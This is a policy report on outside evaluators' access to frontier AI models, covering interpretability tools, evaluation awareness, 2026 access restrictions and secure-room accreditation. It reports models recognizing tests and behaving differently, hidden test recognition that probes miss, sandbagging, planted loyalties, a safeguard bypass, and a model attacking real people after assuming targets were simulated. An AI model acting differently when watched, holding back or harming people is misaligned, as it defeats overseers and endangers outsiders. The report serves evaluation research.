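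*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) avoided this problem by collecting mistakes and odd behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. Three tools that describe activations in words gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone, and this result held with agents from three companies.

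The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but hardly ever connected them. The tool that writes free-form descriptions made the connection explicit in 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports no clear gains for agents from current tools, but it relies on work by Karvonen's group and so adds little independent support. The agents in the experiment could only read activations, not alter them or fine-tune the model, which is where deeper access did best in the other studies. Anyone with black-box access could also settle the experiment's questions by editing the prompt and running it again.

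Whether white-box tools help may depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI auditor look for planted medical biases in 163 models. All three of their white-box tools helped it find a tendency to give Asian patients lower doses. But steering the model toward honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale when the bias was a tendency to treat young patients more aggressively. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). An evaluator has more reason to look inside a model whose reasoning leaves out the real cause of its behavior, but can't know in advance which models those are.

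### Tests that the model recognizes

If a model recognizes a black-box test and behaves better because of it, the result doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Running more samples, even 30,000, reduces random error but doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognize those samples as tests too.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness in their system cards by having an AI judge count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such mentions were so frequent.

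A model can mention being tested less often even as it gets better at recognizing tests, so a falling count of mentions can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11 percent of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 percent. But when the testers asked afterwards whether the conversation had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Asking afterwards isn't conclusive either, since the question itself may prompt the model to recognize a test it hadn't noticed before.

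Researchers still disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

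Even without white-box access, evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by making the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with records of the institute's everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent, to find out whether the tasks or the surrounding software reveal that the model is being tested. White-box access also lets evaluators change the model's activations so that it treats the test as ordinary use. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a specially trained model, and the behavior it showed only in tests decreased.

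It has proved harder to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol seems to track recognition fairly well. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared 5 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent when the instructions said the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten probes, including one from Anthropic, and two other families of tools. None worked reliably, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. For now, researchers can't use a model's activations to confirm that a low count of test recognition in a system card means the model rarely recognized tests.

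### Which questions need which access

The experiments suggest the following division, which gives the least access likely to be enough, assuming the evaluator has time to use it.

| Question | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with a dangerous task? | Queries, if the answer is yes | One working answer proves it |
| Which part of a prompt causes a mistake? | Queries | Evaluators can edit the prompt and run it again |
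| Does the model have a bad habit that shows in many conversations? | Queries, with prefilling and similar options | These beat white-box tools in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Is dangerous knowledge gone or only hidden? | Fine-tuning | It recovered knowledge that prompts missed |
| How well could the model do if it is holding back? | Fine-tuning on a correct answer | One example was enough for Cedar and Oak |
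| Does the model have a suspected behavior with an unknown trigger? | Fine-tuning of a small share of the weights | Promising, but Kane and colleagues haven't tried it in a realistic audit |
| Did someone plant a loyalty during training? | Training data | Questions failed unless auditors knew whom the loyalty served |
| Did the model silently recognize a test? | Activations | No method is reliable yet |

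Evaluators can use queries to prove that a model does something dangerous, and they need no deeper access to report it. Queries give much weaker support for a decision to release a model, because that decision depends on what evaluators didn't find. Fine-tuning is the first kind of access to add for release decisions, since it has the best record in these experiments and some developers already sell it to customers. Access to activations matters more for research than for near-term evaluations. Researchers need activations to build a detector that can tell when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They can do much of that work on open-weight models, but someone still has to check the detector on the closed model where it will be used.

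## Access limited by invitation and by nationality: three cases from 2026

Levels such as AL1 and AL3 describe what evaluators can do with a model once they have it. In 2026, two other kinds of restriction determined whether several government bodies could use a model at all. One was an approved list, which limits use of a model to the organizations named on it. The other was a bar by nationality, which excludes people because of their citizenship or immigration status, regardless of who employs them.

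These restrictions are independent of the depth of access. An organization on an approved list may only be able to type questions. UK AISI had enough access to help test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, but three days after the release a US order barred foreign nationals from the model, presumably including most of the institute's staff.

### Claude Mythos Preview: about 40 invitations

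Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but chose not to release it publicly because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing program gave access to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which Anthropic named, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, banks and power plants, was not on the list, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the agency. Anthropic had only briefed CISA about the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does both spying and defense, did have the model, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security.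 The NSA's British counterparts said openly that they had access through UK AISI. So if the anonymous sources are right, British intelligence could use an American model before the main civilian cyber defense agency in the United States could.

Anthropic's stated reason for keeping the list short doesn't explain why CISA wasn't on it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

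CISA got full access in early June, about two months after the first organizations. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) attributes the date to two anonymous sources, one of them a US official. The official said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet told the agency clearly how it should use the model. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials had meanwhile discussed having CISA coordinate scans across all federal agencies.

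By early July, a CISA team that runs simulated attacks was using Mythos to search the government's code for flaws. Three people told Reuters about the work, and two of them said it had already found many vulnerabilities, according to *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026). Nobody has disclosed which agencies' code the team searched or how serious the flaws were.

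This case has the best-documented harm of the three. Most of the flaws that CISA found in June and July probably already existed in April, and the agency could have begun looking for them two months earlier. But the missing invitation may not explain the whole delay. CISA had a third fewer people and no instructions from the White House, so it might not have started scanning in April even if Anthropic had invited it.

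Mythos's abilities seem to justify some caution about who gets it. Senator Mark Warner said that the general in charge of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This account is secondhand, and Paganini takes it from The Economist, but a US official also told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. These abilities are a good reason both to keep such a model from the public and to give it quickly to the agency that defends civilian networks.

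### The June directive: a bar on foreign nationals

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, and explicitly included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic described the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter to Bloomberg.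 Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic's statement.

#### Why the government acted

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both positions.

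Anthropic later published its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. If this is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could easily find elsewhere.

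But the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, and they don't show how much further the same method could have gone. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, points out in *AISN #75* that Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so its safety depends on them. The seriousness of the bypass therefore depends on whether it unlocked only one borderline behavior or could have enabled a whole class of attacks. Anthropic says nobody had found a bypass of the second kind.

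Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to CAISI for the analysis. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and their replacement and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public still doesn't know which assessment led to the order.

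#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license, effective immediately, for a certain kind of export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler told Congress that they don't necessarily review these letters.

The letter cited two provisions. One lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

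To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department also needed the rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. The regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a German engineer with a green card should have kept access, while a German colleague on a work visa would have lost it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the rule and gives reasons to doubt that it fits this case.

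The main difficulty is that someone who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology, while someone who sends a question to Anthropic's servers gets back only text. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, and that nobody had used it before to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

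The government could have replied that access might eventually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay answers that export rules don't treat a similar case this way. Giving a foreigner the compiled version of a program, the one a computer runs, isn't a deemed export, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also have argued that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

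The legal case for the controls was strongest as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that the company might need these same people to fix the safeguards. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

#### How access returned

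Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and all of them were American (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The exemption replaced a restriction based on nationality with an approved list, so a Canadian who worked for a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian company could not.

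| Who | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US organizations, including foreign staff | Approved June 26 | July 1 |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Exempt from June 26 | Controls lifted June 30 |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Still waiting on June 30 | July 1 |
| General public | Never available | July 1 |

The public therefore lost access to Fable 5 for just under three weeks. To restore it, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research.

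The government also kept considerable control over who could use the models. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right in the June 26 letter to change the list at any time. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

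In late June, the administration also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that two anonymous people told CNBC both companies' partner lists now need government approval, and that the White House calls participation voluntary.

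#### What work the directive delayed

The directive interrupted a great deal of work, but few specific examples are public. Chatham House lists cyber defenders in partner countries among those who lost access, and Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but neither names a delayed project. University users also lost Fable 5. There is equally little public information about the effect on Anthropic's own safety research, even though its foreign staff were barred from the company's newest models for two weeks or more.

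The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then, Anthropic had already released the model's successor. The export controls had been lifted more than two months earlier, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved partners.

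### UK AISI and Mythos 5.1

That successor, Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1 without prior testing by UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations got access.

In its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to include foreign partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model. The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

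The explanation for the exclusion comes mostly from anonymous sources. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

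Two days before Politico's report, the companies had released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI wouldn't be able to test the companies' new models, but the reported request was only to let US authorities go first. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra fits such a policy if the American testers had already finished. However, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal, because if the American tests last until the release date, the British testers have no time left to test the model before release.

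On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The restriction seems to have lasted up to six weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed but did not require developers to share their models, and neither Butcher nor Reuters mentions a later British test of Mythos 5.1.

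#### What British testing adds

Nobody has identified a danger in Mythos 5.1 that UK AISI would have caught, but the institute's work on earlier models gives some idea of what it might have contributed. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In a July test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software that others rely on.

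UK AISI recreated the situation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so the finding is about such models in general. It came from a tester outside the United States.

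The incident can also support the American position, since it shows that testing a model can put outsiders at risk. But that risk is a reason to require better containment from every tester, including American ones. The official reason, protecting American systems first, justifies giving US defenders access before the general public. It is a weaker reason to keep a model from an allied government's testers, who had handled earlier versions before release.

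American testing is also an incomplete substitute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The Center for AI Safety relayed June reports that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI followed that instruction, outside researchers would learn less from an American test than from an equally good one published by UK AISI.

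Some observers thought Britain had relied too heavily on goodwill. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute with "no teeth" can only test what companies volunteer, and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might not have solved this problem, because a developer could have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, expected more such exclusions and called any British strategy that depends on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

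### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, but gave about 40 organizations access. If a developer judged a later model too dangerous even for selected partners, it could limit the model to its own staff.

Keeping a model internal wouldn't make it safe, because it could still do harm through the work the company gives it, and someone could steal it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian in October that AI companies' security wouldn't stop a hostile country from taking their models.

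Outside testers could find it harder to get access to an internal model than to Mythos 5.1. The June executive order asks developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, but a model that is never released has no release date to count back from. Outsiders may not even know that it exists. Journalists and British officials were able to notice the missing test of Mythos 5.1 and press for access because Anthropic had announced the model.

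## Secure rooms and their accreditation

The NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories already have protected rooms for classified work. A company or university that joins their work usually has to build a room or find one to share, and a government official has to approve either arrangement.

### SCIFs and other classified rooms

Anyone who handles sensitive compartmented information (SCI) must do so in an accredited SCI facility (SCIF), and this covers conversations as well as documents and computers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set this rule in Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). A SCIF has to keep intruders out and keep conversations and electronic signals from escaping.

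An ordinary classified office holds material that isn't in any compartment, which security staff call "collateral" information. It has locks, safes and rules about who may enter, but it doesn't have to meet the SCIF standard. Whether a report has to go in a SCIF depends on whether it is in a compartment, not on its classification level. A Top Secret report can stay in an ordinary classified office if it is outside any compartment, but even a Secret report has to go in a SCIF if it is inside one. Tests that use nuclear weapon designs need a room approved for Restricted Data, which isn't necessarily a SCIF.

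The third kind of room is a special access program facility. A special access program puts extra restrictions on one secret, often a weapon under development, and keeps its own list of people who may know about it. Slides by the Society of American Military Engineers, SAME (2026), list separate Department of Defense manuals for these facilities and for SCIFs. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) still allows an intelligence agency to accredit a special access facility as a SCIF if its owner built and runs it to SCIF specifications.

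### From sponsor to accreditation

A company can apply for a SCIF only if it has a sponsor, a government agency that wants it to do work requiring one. The head of an intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs or delegate the decision to a single accrediting official. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accredits SCIFs for Department of Defense contractors.

The accrediting official reviews the design and a construction security plan before construction starts. The plan sets out who may work on the site and how the owner will stop anyone from hiding a listening device in a wall. A company that builds before this review may have to tear out finished work.

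After construction, the official or a deputy inspects the room and checks the paperwork, which includes operating procedures, an emergency plan and a detailed checklist of the room's features. A specialist also reviews whether stray signals from the equipment could reveal information. The government calls this field TEMPEST. The official can also order a search for hidden listening devices.

If the room is approved, its owner receives a letter of accreditation. The letter states what people may do in the room, including whether they may hold classified discussions, and whether storage is "open" or "closed". With open storage, classified material can stay out when nobody is there, while with closed storage it must be locked in a safe. AI testers often leave a computer running overnight, which a room with closed storage may not allow.

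Inspectors return at least every five years. The room needs a new accreditation under the standards that then apply after major modifications or a change in the threat or the sensitivity of the work. An agency can waive part of the standard or add to it if it documents why its mission requires this. The official who grants a waiver can't also accredit the room.

### What a room costs

No official or audited figure for the cost of building an ordinary SCIF seems to be public. In September 2026, the Department of Defense said permanent classified facilities can take "significant time and investment" but gave no amount. Many of the quoted prices come from firms that sell SCIFs, so they are a poor basis for a budget.

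The specifications show where the money goes. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes 2025 changes to the standard that called for radio-frequency shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. The materials it lists for blocking stray signals include shielded cables, power-line filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides of the room. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore expected that many existing SCIFs, if not most, would need a complete rebuild, and warned that upgrading a room could cost more than replacing it.

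Contractors were supposed to write plans for meeting the new standard by the end of 2025, but the government dropped this requirement on May 4, 2026. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) explains that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies, that a revision is coming, and that rooms already accredited may have to meet it. Anyone who builds a SCIF now risks paying for part of it twice. Cushman & Wakefield is a property firm and Stolley and her colleagues are lawyers who advise on SCIF leases, so both have a commercial reason to urge early action, but the uncertainty about the next version is real.

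### How long accreditation takes

MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on delays. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, and the Department of Defense's intelligence and security office paid for the study. Between July and November 2025, researchers gathered information from 105 organizations through interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. The organizations were 65 defense contractors (12 of them universities and colleges), five companies with no recent defense contracts, 21 firms that sell security services and 14 industry councils or consortiums.

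The report often gives a much larger figure, 6,734 companies. MITRE got this number by adding together the 105 organizations that took part, the 3,269 companies that the security firms represent, and the 3,360 that the councils represent. The 6,629 represented companies didn't answer questions themselves, and MITRE may have counted some of them twice, because a company can hire a security firm and also belong to a council.

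MITRE recruited participants through conferences, industry groups and government offices, and companies with complaints may have been more willing to take part. It promised participants anonymity because some feared losing contracts if they spoke openly. It interviewed only a few government leaders, so the officials who approve rooms had little chance to explain their decisions. This kind of study is a good way to identify problems but a much weaker way to measure how often they occur.

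Participants reported that SCIF accreditation took from several months to over a year. They said the wait depended partly on which DIA regional office handled the application. One company submitted the same documents that another site had used, but its review took three times as long because its regional office wanted different evidence. Another had a finished room and cleared engineers who couldn't start work because the review had stalled for months without explanation.

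Stolley and colleagues give a longer typical time for accreditation, 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield estimates 12 to 24 months or more for the whole process, from planning through construction to accreditation. These figures are hard to reconcile, and neither source explains how it reached them. A team without a room will probably wait more than a year, but nobody has published data good enough to estimate how much more.

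The variation in review times also makes planning difficult. A team can plan around a slow review if it knows when the review will end. Otherwise it has to pay for temporary space, drive its staff to a distant SCIF or postpone the work. MITRE heard of companies doing each of these.

Some participants wanted the Army, Navy and Air Force to accredit SCIFs again, as they did until early 2021. MITRE advised against this because the department had moved the job to DIA partly in response to complaints that the services were inconsistent. MITRE instead recommended lending experienced staff to DIA until the backlog clears, setting deadlines for each stage and publishing every region's waiting times. Publishing the waiting times would cost little and would show whether the regional differences are as large as contractors believe.

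### Sharing a room that already exists

A team can avoid construction by using someone else's SCIF. Two principles are supposed to make this easy. Reciprocity means that one agency accepts another's accreditation without repeating the inspection, and ODNI requires it for any SCIF that meets the standard without a waiver. Co-use means that two programs or organizations share one room under a written agreement.

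Officials from both the host and the tenant have to sign a co-use agreement. The tenant accepts the room as accredited and normally pays for any changes it needs, such as converting closed storage to open. Using the host's computers requires separate approval from the official responsible for them. In a contractor's SCIF, every contract or proposal needs its own agreement with an end date, so a team that wins a second contract has to apply again to work in the same room.

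The rules allow minor exceptions. A SCIF can store another organization's material for up to seven days without an agreement, and its security officer can occasionally lend a conference room for a classified discussion. An AI evaluator could use these exceptions to brief officials on results, but not to run a month of tests.

It is hard to establish how long approval takes. Four companies told MITRE they had waited an average of 10 weeks for SCIF co-use, and the figures seven companies gave for special access facilities averaged 16.6 weeks. The longest wait MITRE reports is 52 weeks for both kinds of room. But four waits that average 10 weeks add up to only 40, so the 52-week SCIF wait can't be one of the four. It may come from an interview or from a separate question about the worst case. With samples this small, one more company could change either average considerably.

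Even 10 weeks is far longer than evaluators usually get with a model before its release. An evaluator who applied for shared space only after a developer offered access would still be waiting when the model came out, so the room has to be ready before anyone knows which model will be tested in it.

MITRE calls co-use uncommon, but 67 percent of the companies that answered its questionnaire had an active co-use agreement for a SCIF, and 77 percent had one for a special access facility. Both could be true if most companies have one agreement and would like several. The percentages do show that sharing is possible, and that the complaints are mainly about how slow and unpredictable it is.

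One company supporting a special access program had to stop work and build a second secure facility in a commercial building that already had an accredited one. The program's government customer had offered the company space in the existing facility, which exceeded the requirements for ordinary classified work and had shielding against stray signals. The customer was also willing to let inspectors in and to put the protections in writing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' handling of classified information, refused the arrangement, reportedly over control of a single door. The company could identify no security benefit from building the second facility.

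MITRE's report doesn't include DCSA's version of these events, and the agency may have had a reason that it couldn't share with the company. But MITRE heard a similar story from another program, which built a new server room with its own ventilation and power supply because its request to use accredited space in the same building, though not refused, wasn't approved in time.

Hosts also have legitimate reasons for caution. People who share a SCIF may not have permission to know about each other's programs, and the host has to keep them from seeing or overhearing what they shouldn't. MITRE attributes much of the reluctance to misunderstanding of the rules, but it had too few government interviews to say how many refusals were justified.

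### AI work inside a SCIF

Most AI researchers work on a laptop with an internet connection. They send questions to a model on the developer's servers, download free software as they need it and ask colleagues for help when something breaks. They can't do any of this in the usual way in a SCIF, where phones and smartwatches stay outside and the computers have no connection to the ordinary internet. Medical devices and aids such as screen readers can also be a problem, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended clearer guidance on how agencies should evaluate them for use in SCIFs.

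The model therefore has to run on separate hardware. One option is to put that hardware in the room. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the weights alone fill 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model only just fits. The server can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as seven portable heaters, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that has to be removed from the room. New power lines and air ducts have to pass through walls designed to keep information from getting out. If the accrediting official considers this a major modification, the whole room needs a new accreditation.

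Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight can take more than ten times as much memory as running the model, because the computer has to store gradients and other values for each weight. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less, so a team with one server in a SCIF would probably have to use those. The developer also has to agree to put a copy of its weights in a room it doesn't control. With an open-weight model, the team can bring in its own copy without negotiating with the developer.

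The other option is to leave the model in a protected data center and connect the room to it over a classified network, so that the room needs only terminals and a connection. In May 2026, the Department of Defense announced that companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would make their technology available on its classified systems. But participants told MITRE that it frequently takes contractors two years to get a link to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information, and that the contract that required the link often ends before it is ready. The computer system also needs its own authority to operate.

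Even when everyone sharing an accredited SCIF has the same clearances, its network can be off limits to some of them. The reciprocity rule covers the room, but MITRE found that it often doesn't extend to the systems inside.

Everything else the testers need must come in through a controlled transfer. Someone requests a file, security staff check it for malicious code, and an authorized person copies it across and records the transfer. Larger programs use a "cross-domain solution", a system between two networks that lets through only data that meets set rules. These systems need approval too. One contractor told MITRE that its system took months to approve, although another program's system with the same design had taken weeks.

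Because of these transfers, small mistakes cause long delays for an AI evaluator. A test may depend on dozens of free software packages, and if one is missing or out of date, the evaluator can't just download it. A correction to the test has to go through the same checks. Before the results leave, somebody has to review them for classified content, often by hand, because each passage's classification labels tend to get lost when a file moves between networks.

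Teams can avoid some of this by building and debugging their tests outside the secure room, on an open-weight model with harmless questions, and bringing in only the finished version. This works well for a fixed set of questions, but much less well for exploratory research, where researchers usually don't know what software they'll need until they see the first results.

### Enough rooms, but not where people need them

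The Department of Defense has said it has enough SCIF capacity for its current needs, according to MITRE, which didn't verify the claim. If it is correct, the remaining questions are whether the rooms are near the people who need them and whether their owners let those people in.

The evidence suggests that small companies often lack ready access to a SCIF. They usually work as subcontractors to a larger company, the prime contractor, and depend on its SCIF. Some waited months for entry even though they already had the right clearances. Prime contractors have kept them out for lack of space, because of how they read the security rules, or for business reasons, and the government usually doesn't require them to share. MITRE also heard of buildings with several nearly identical SCIFs, each belonging to a different part of the department, while programs nearby couldn't use any of them.

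The department could therefore have enough seats in total while many small companies have none. Its announcement of about 50 mobile SCIFs in September 2026 supports this conclusion, as it called access to secure infrastructure a "persistent barrier" for companies. The claim that capacity is sufficient will be hard to confirm or refute until someone publishes a count of how many accredited seats are empty and where.

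### Proposals for opening up rooms

MITRE's first proposal is to enforce the existing reciprocity rule. The Secretary of Defense would issue a memorandum stating that "a SCIF is a SCIF" throughout the department. Any office that refused to accept an existing accreditation would have to explain why in writing, and contractors could appeal.

A memorandum that only repeated the rule would probably achieve little, because ODNI has required SCIFs to be available for reciprocal use since 2010. One of MITRE's participants said that everyone agrees with reciprocity on paper but "no one seems obligated to honor" it in practice. The written explanation and the appeal are the useful parts, because an official can now demand another inspection without consequences for their own office. The change would need no construction, and an agency with a real security concern could still refuse.

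MITRE would similarly replace individually negotiated co-use agreements with standard ones, and would require a program that wanted a new facility to show first why it couldn't use an existing one. This would have helped the company that had to build a second facility, provided that DCSA accepted the standard agreement. It would also reduce DCSA's workload. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the agency conducts less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities. A reform that gave DCSA more requests to review individually would make the delays worse.

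The second proposal is a registry of accredited rooms, with their locations, sponsors and available capacity. Contracting officers could look for empty space before approving new construction. The intelligence agencies already have to report every SCIF to a central inventory and update their entries within 30 days, so much of the information should already exist. The registry would add a current record of free space, which each facility's security officer would maintain. Those officers may have little reason to advertise empty seats to outsiders.

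A list of the country's secure rooms would be valuable to a foreign spy, so MITRE wants to keep the registry on JWICS, a Top Secret network. People generally need a SCIF to use JWICS, so a small company looking for its first room couldn't search the registry itself and would have to ask an official to do it. The registry would mainly help companies that already have a government sponsor willing to search it for them.

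The third proposal is to encourage commercial providers that rent out accredited rooms with classified networks already installed. This seems the best fit for a small AI evaluator that needs a SCIF for only a few months. Large contractors told MITRE they preferred their own facilities but might rent when they temporarily lost a room or had a sudden increase in work.

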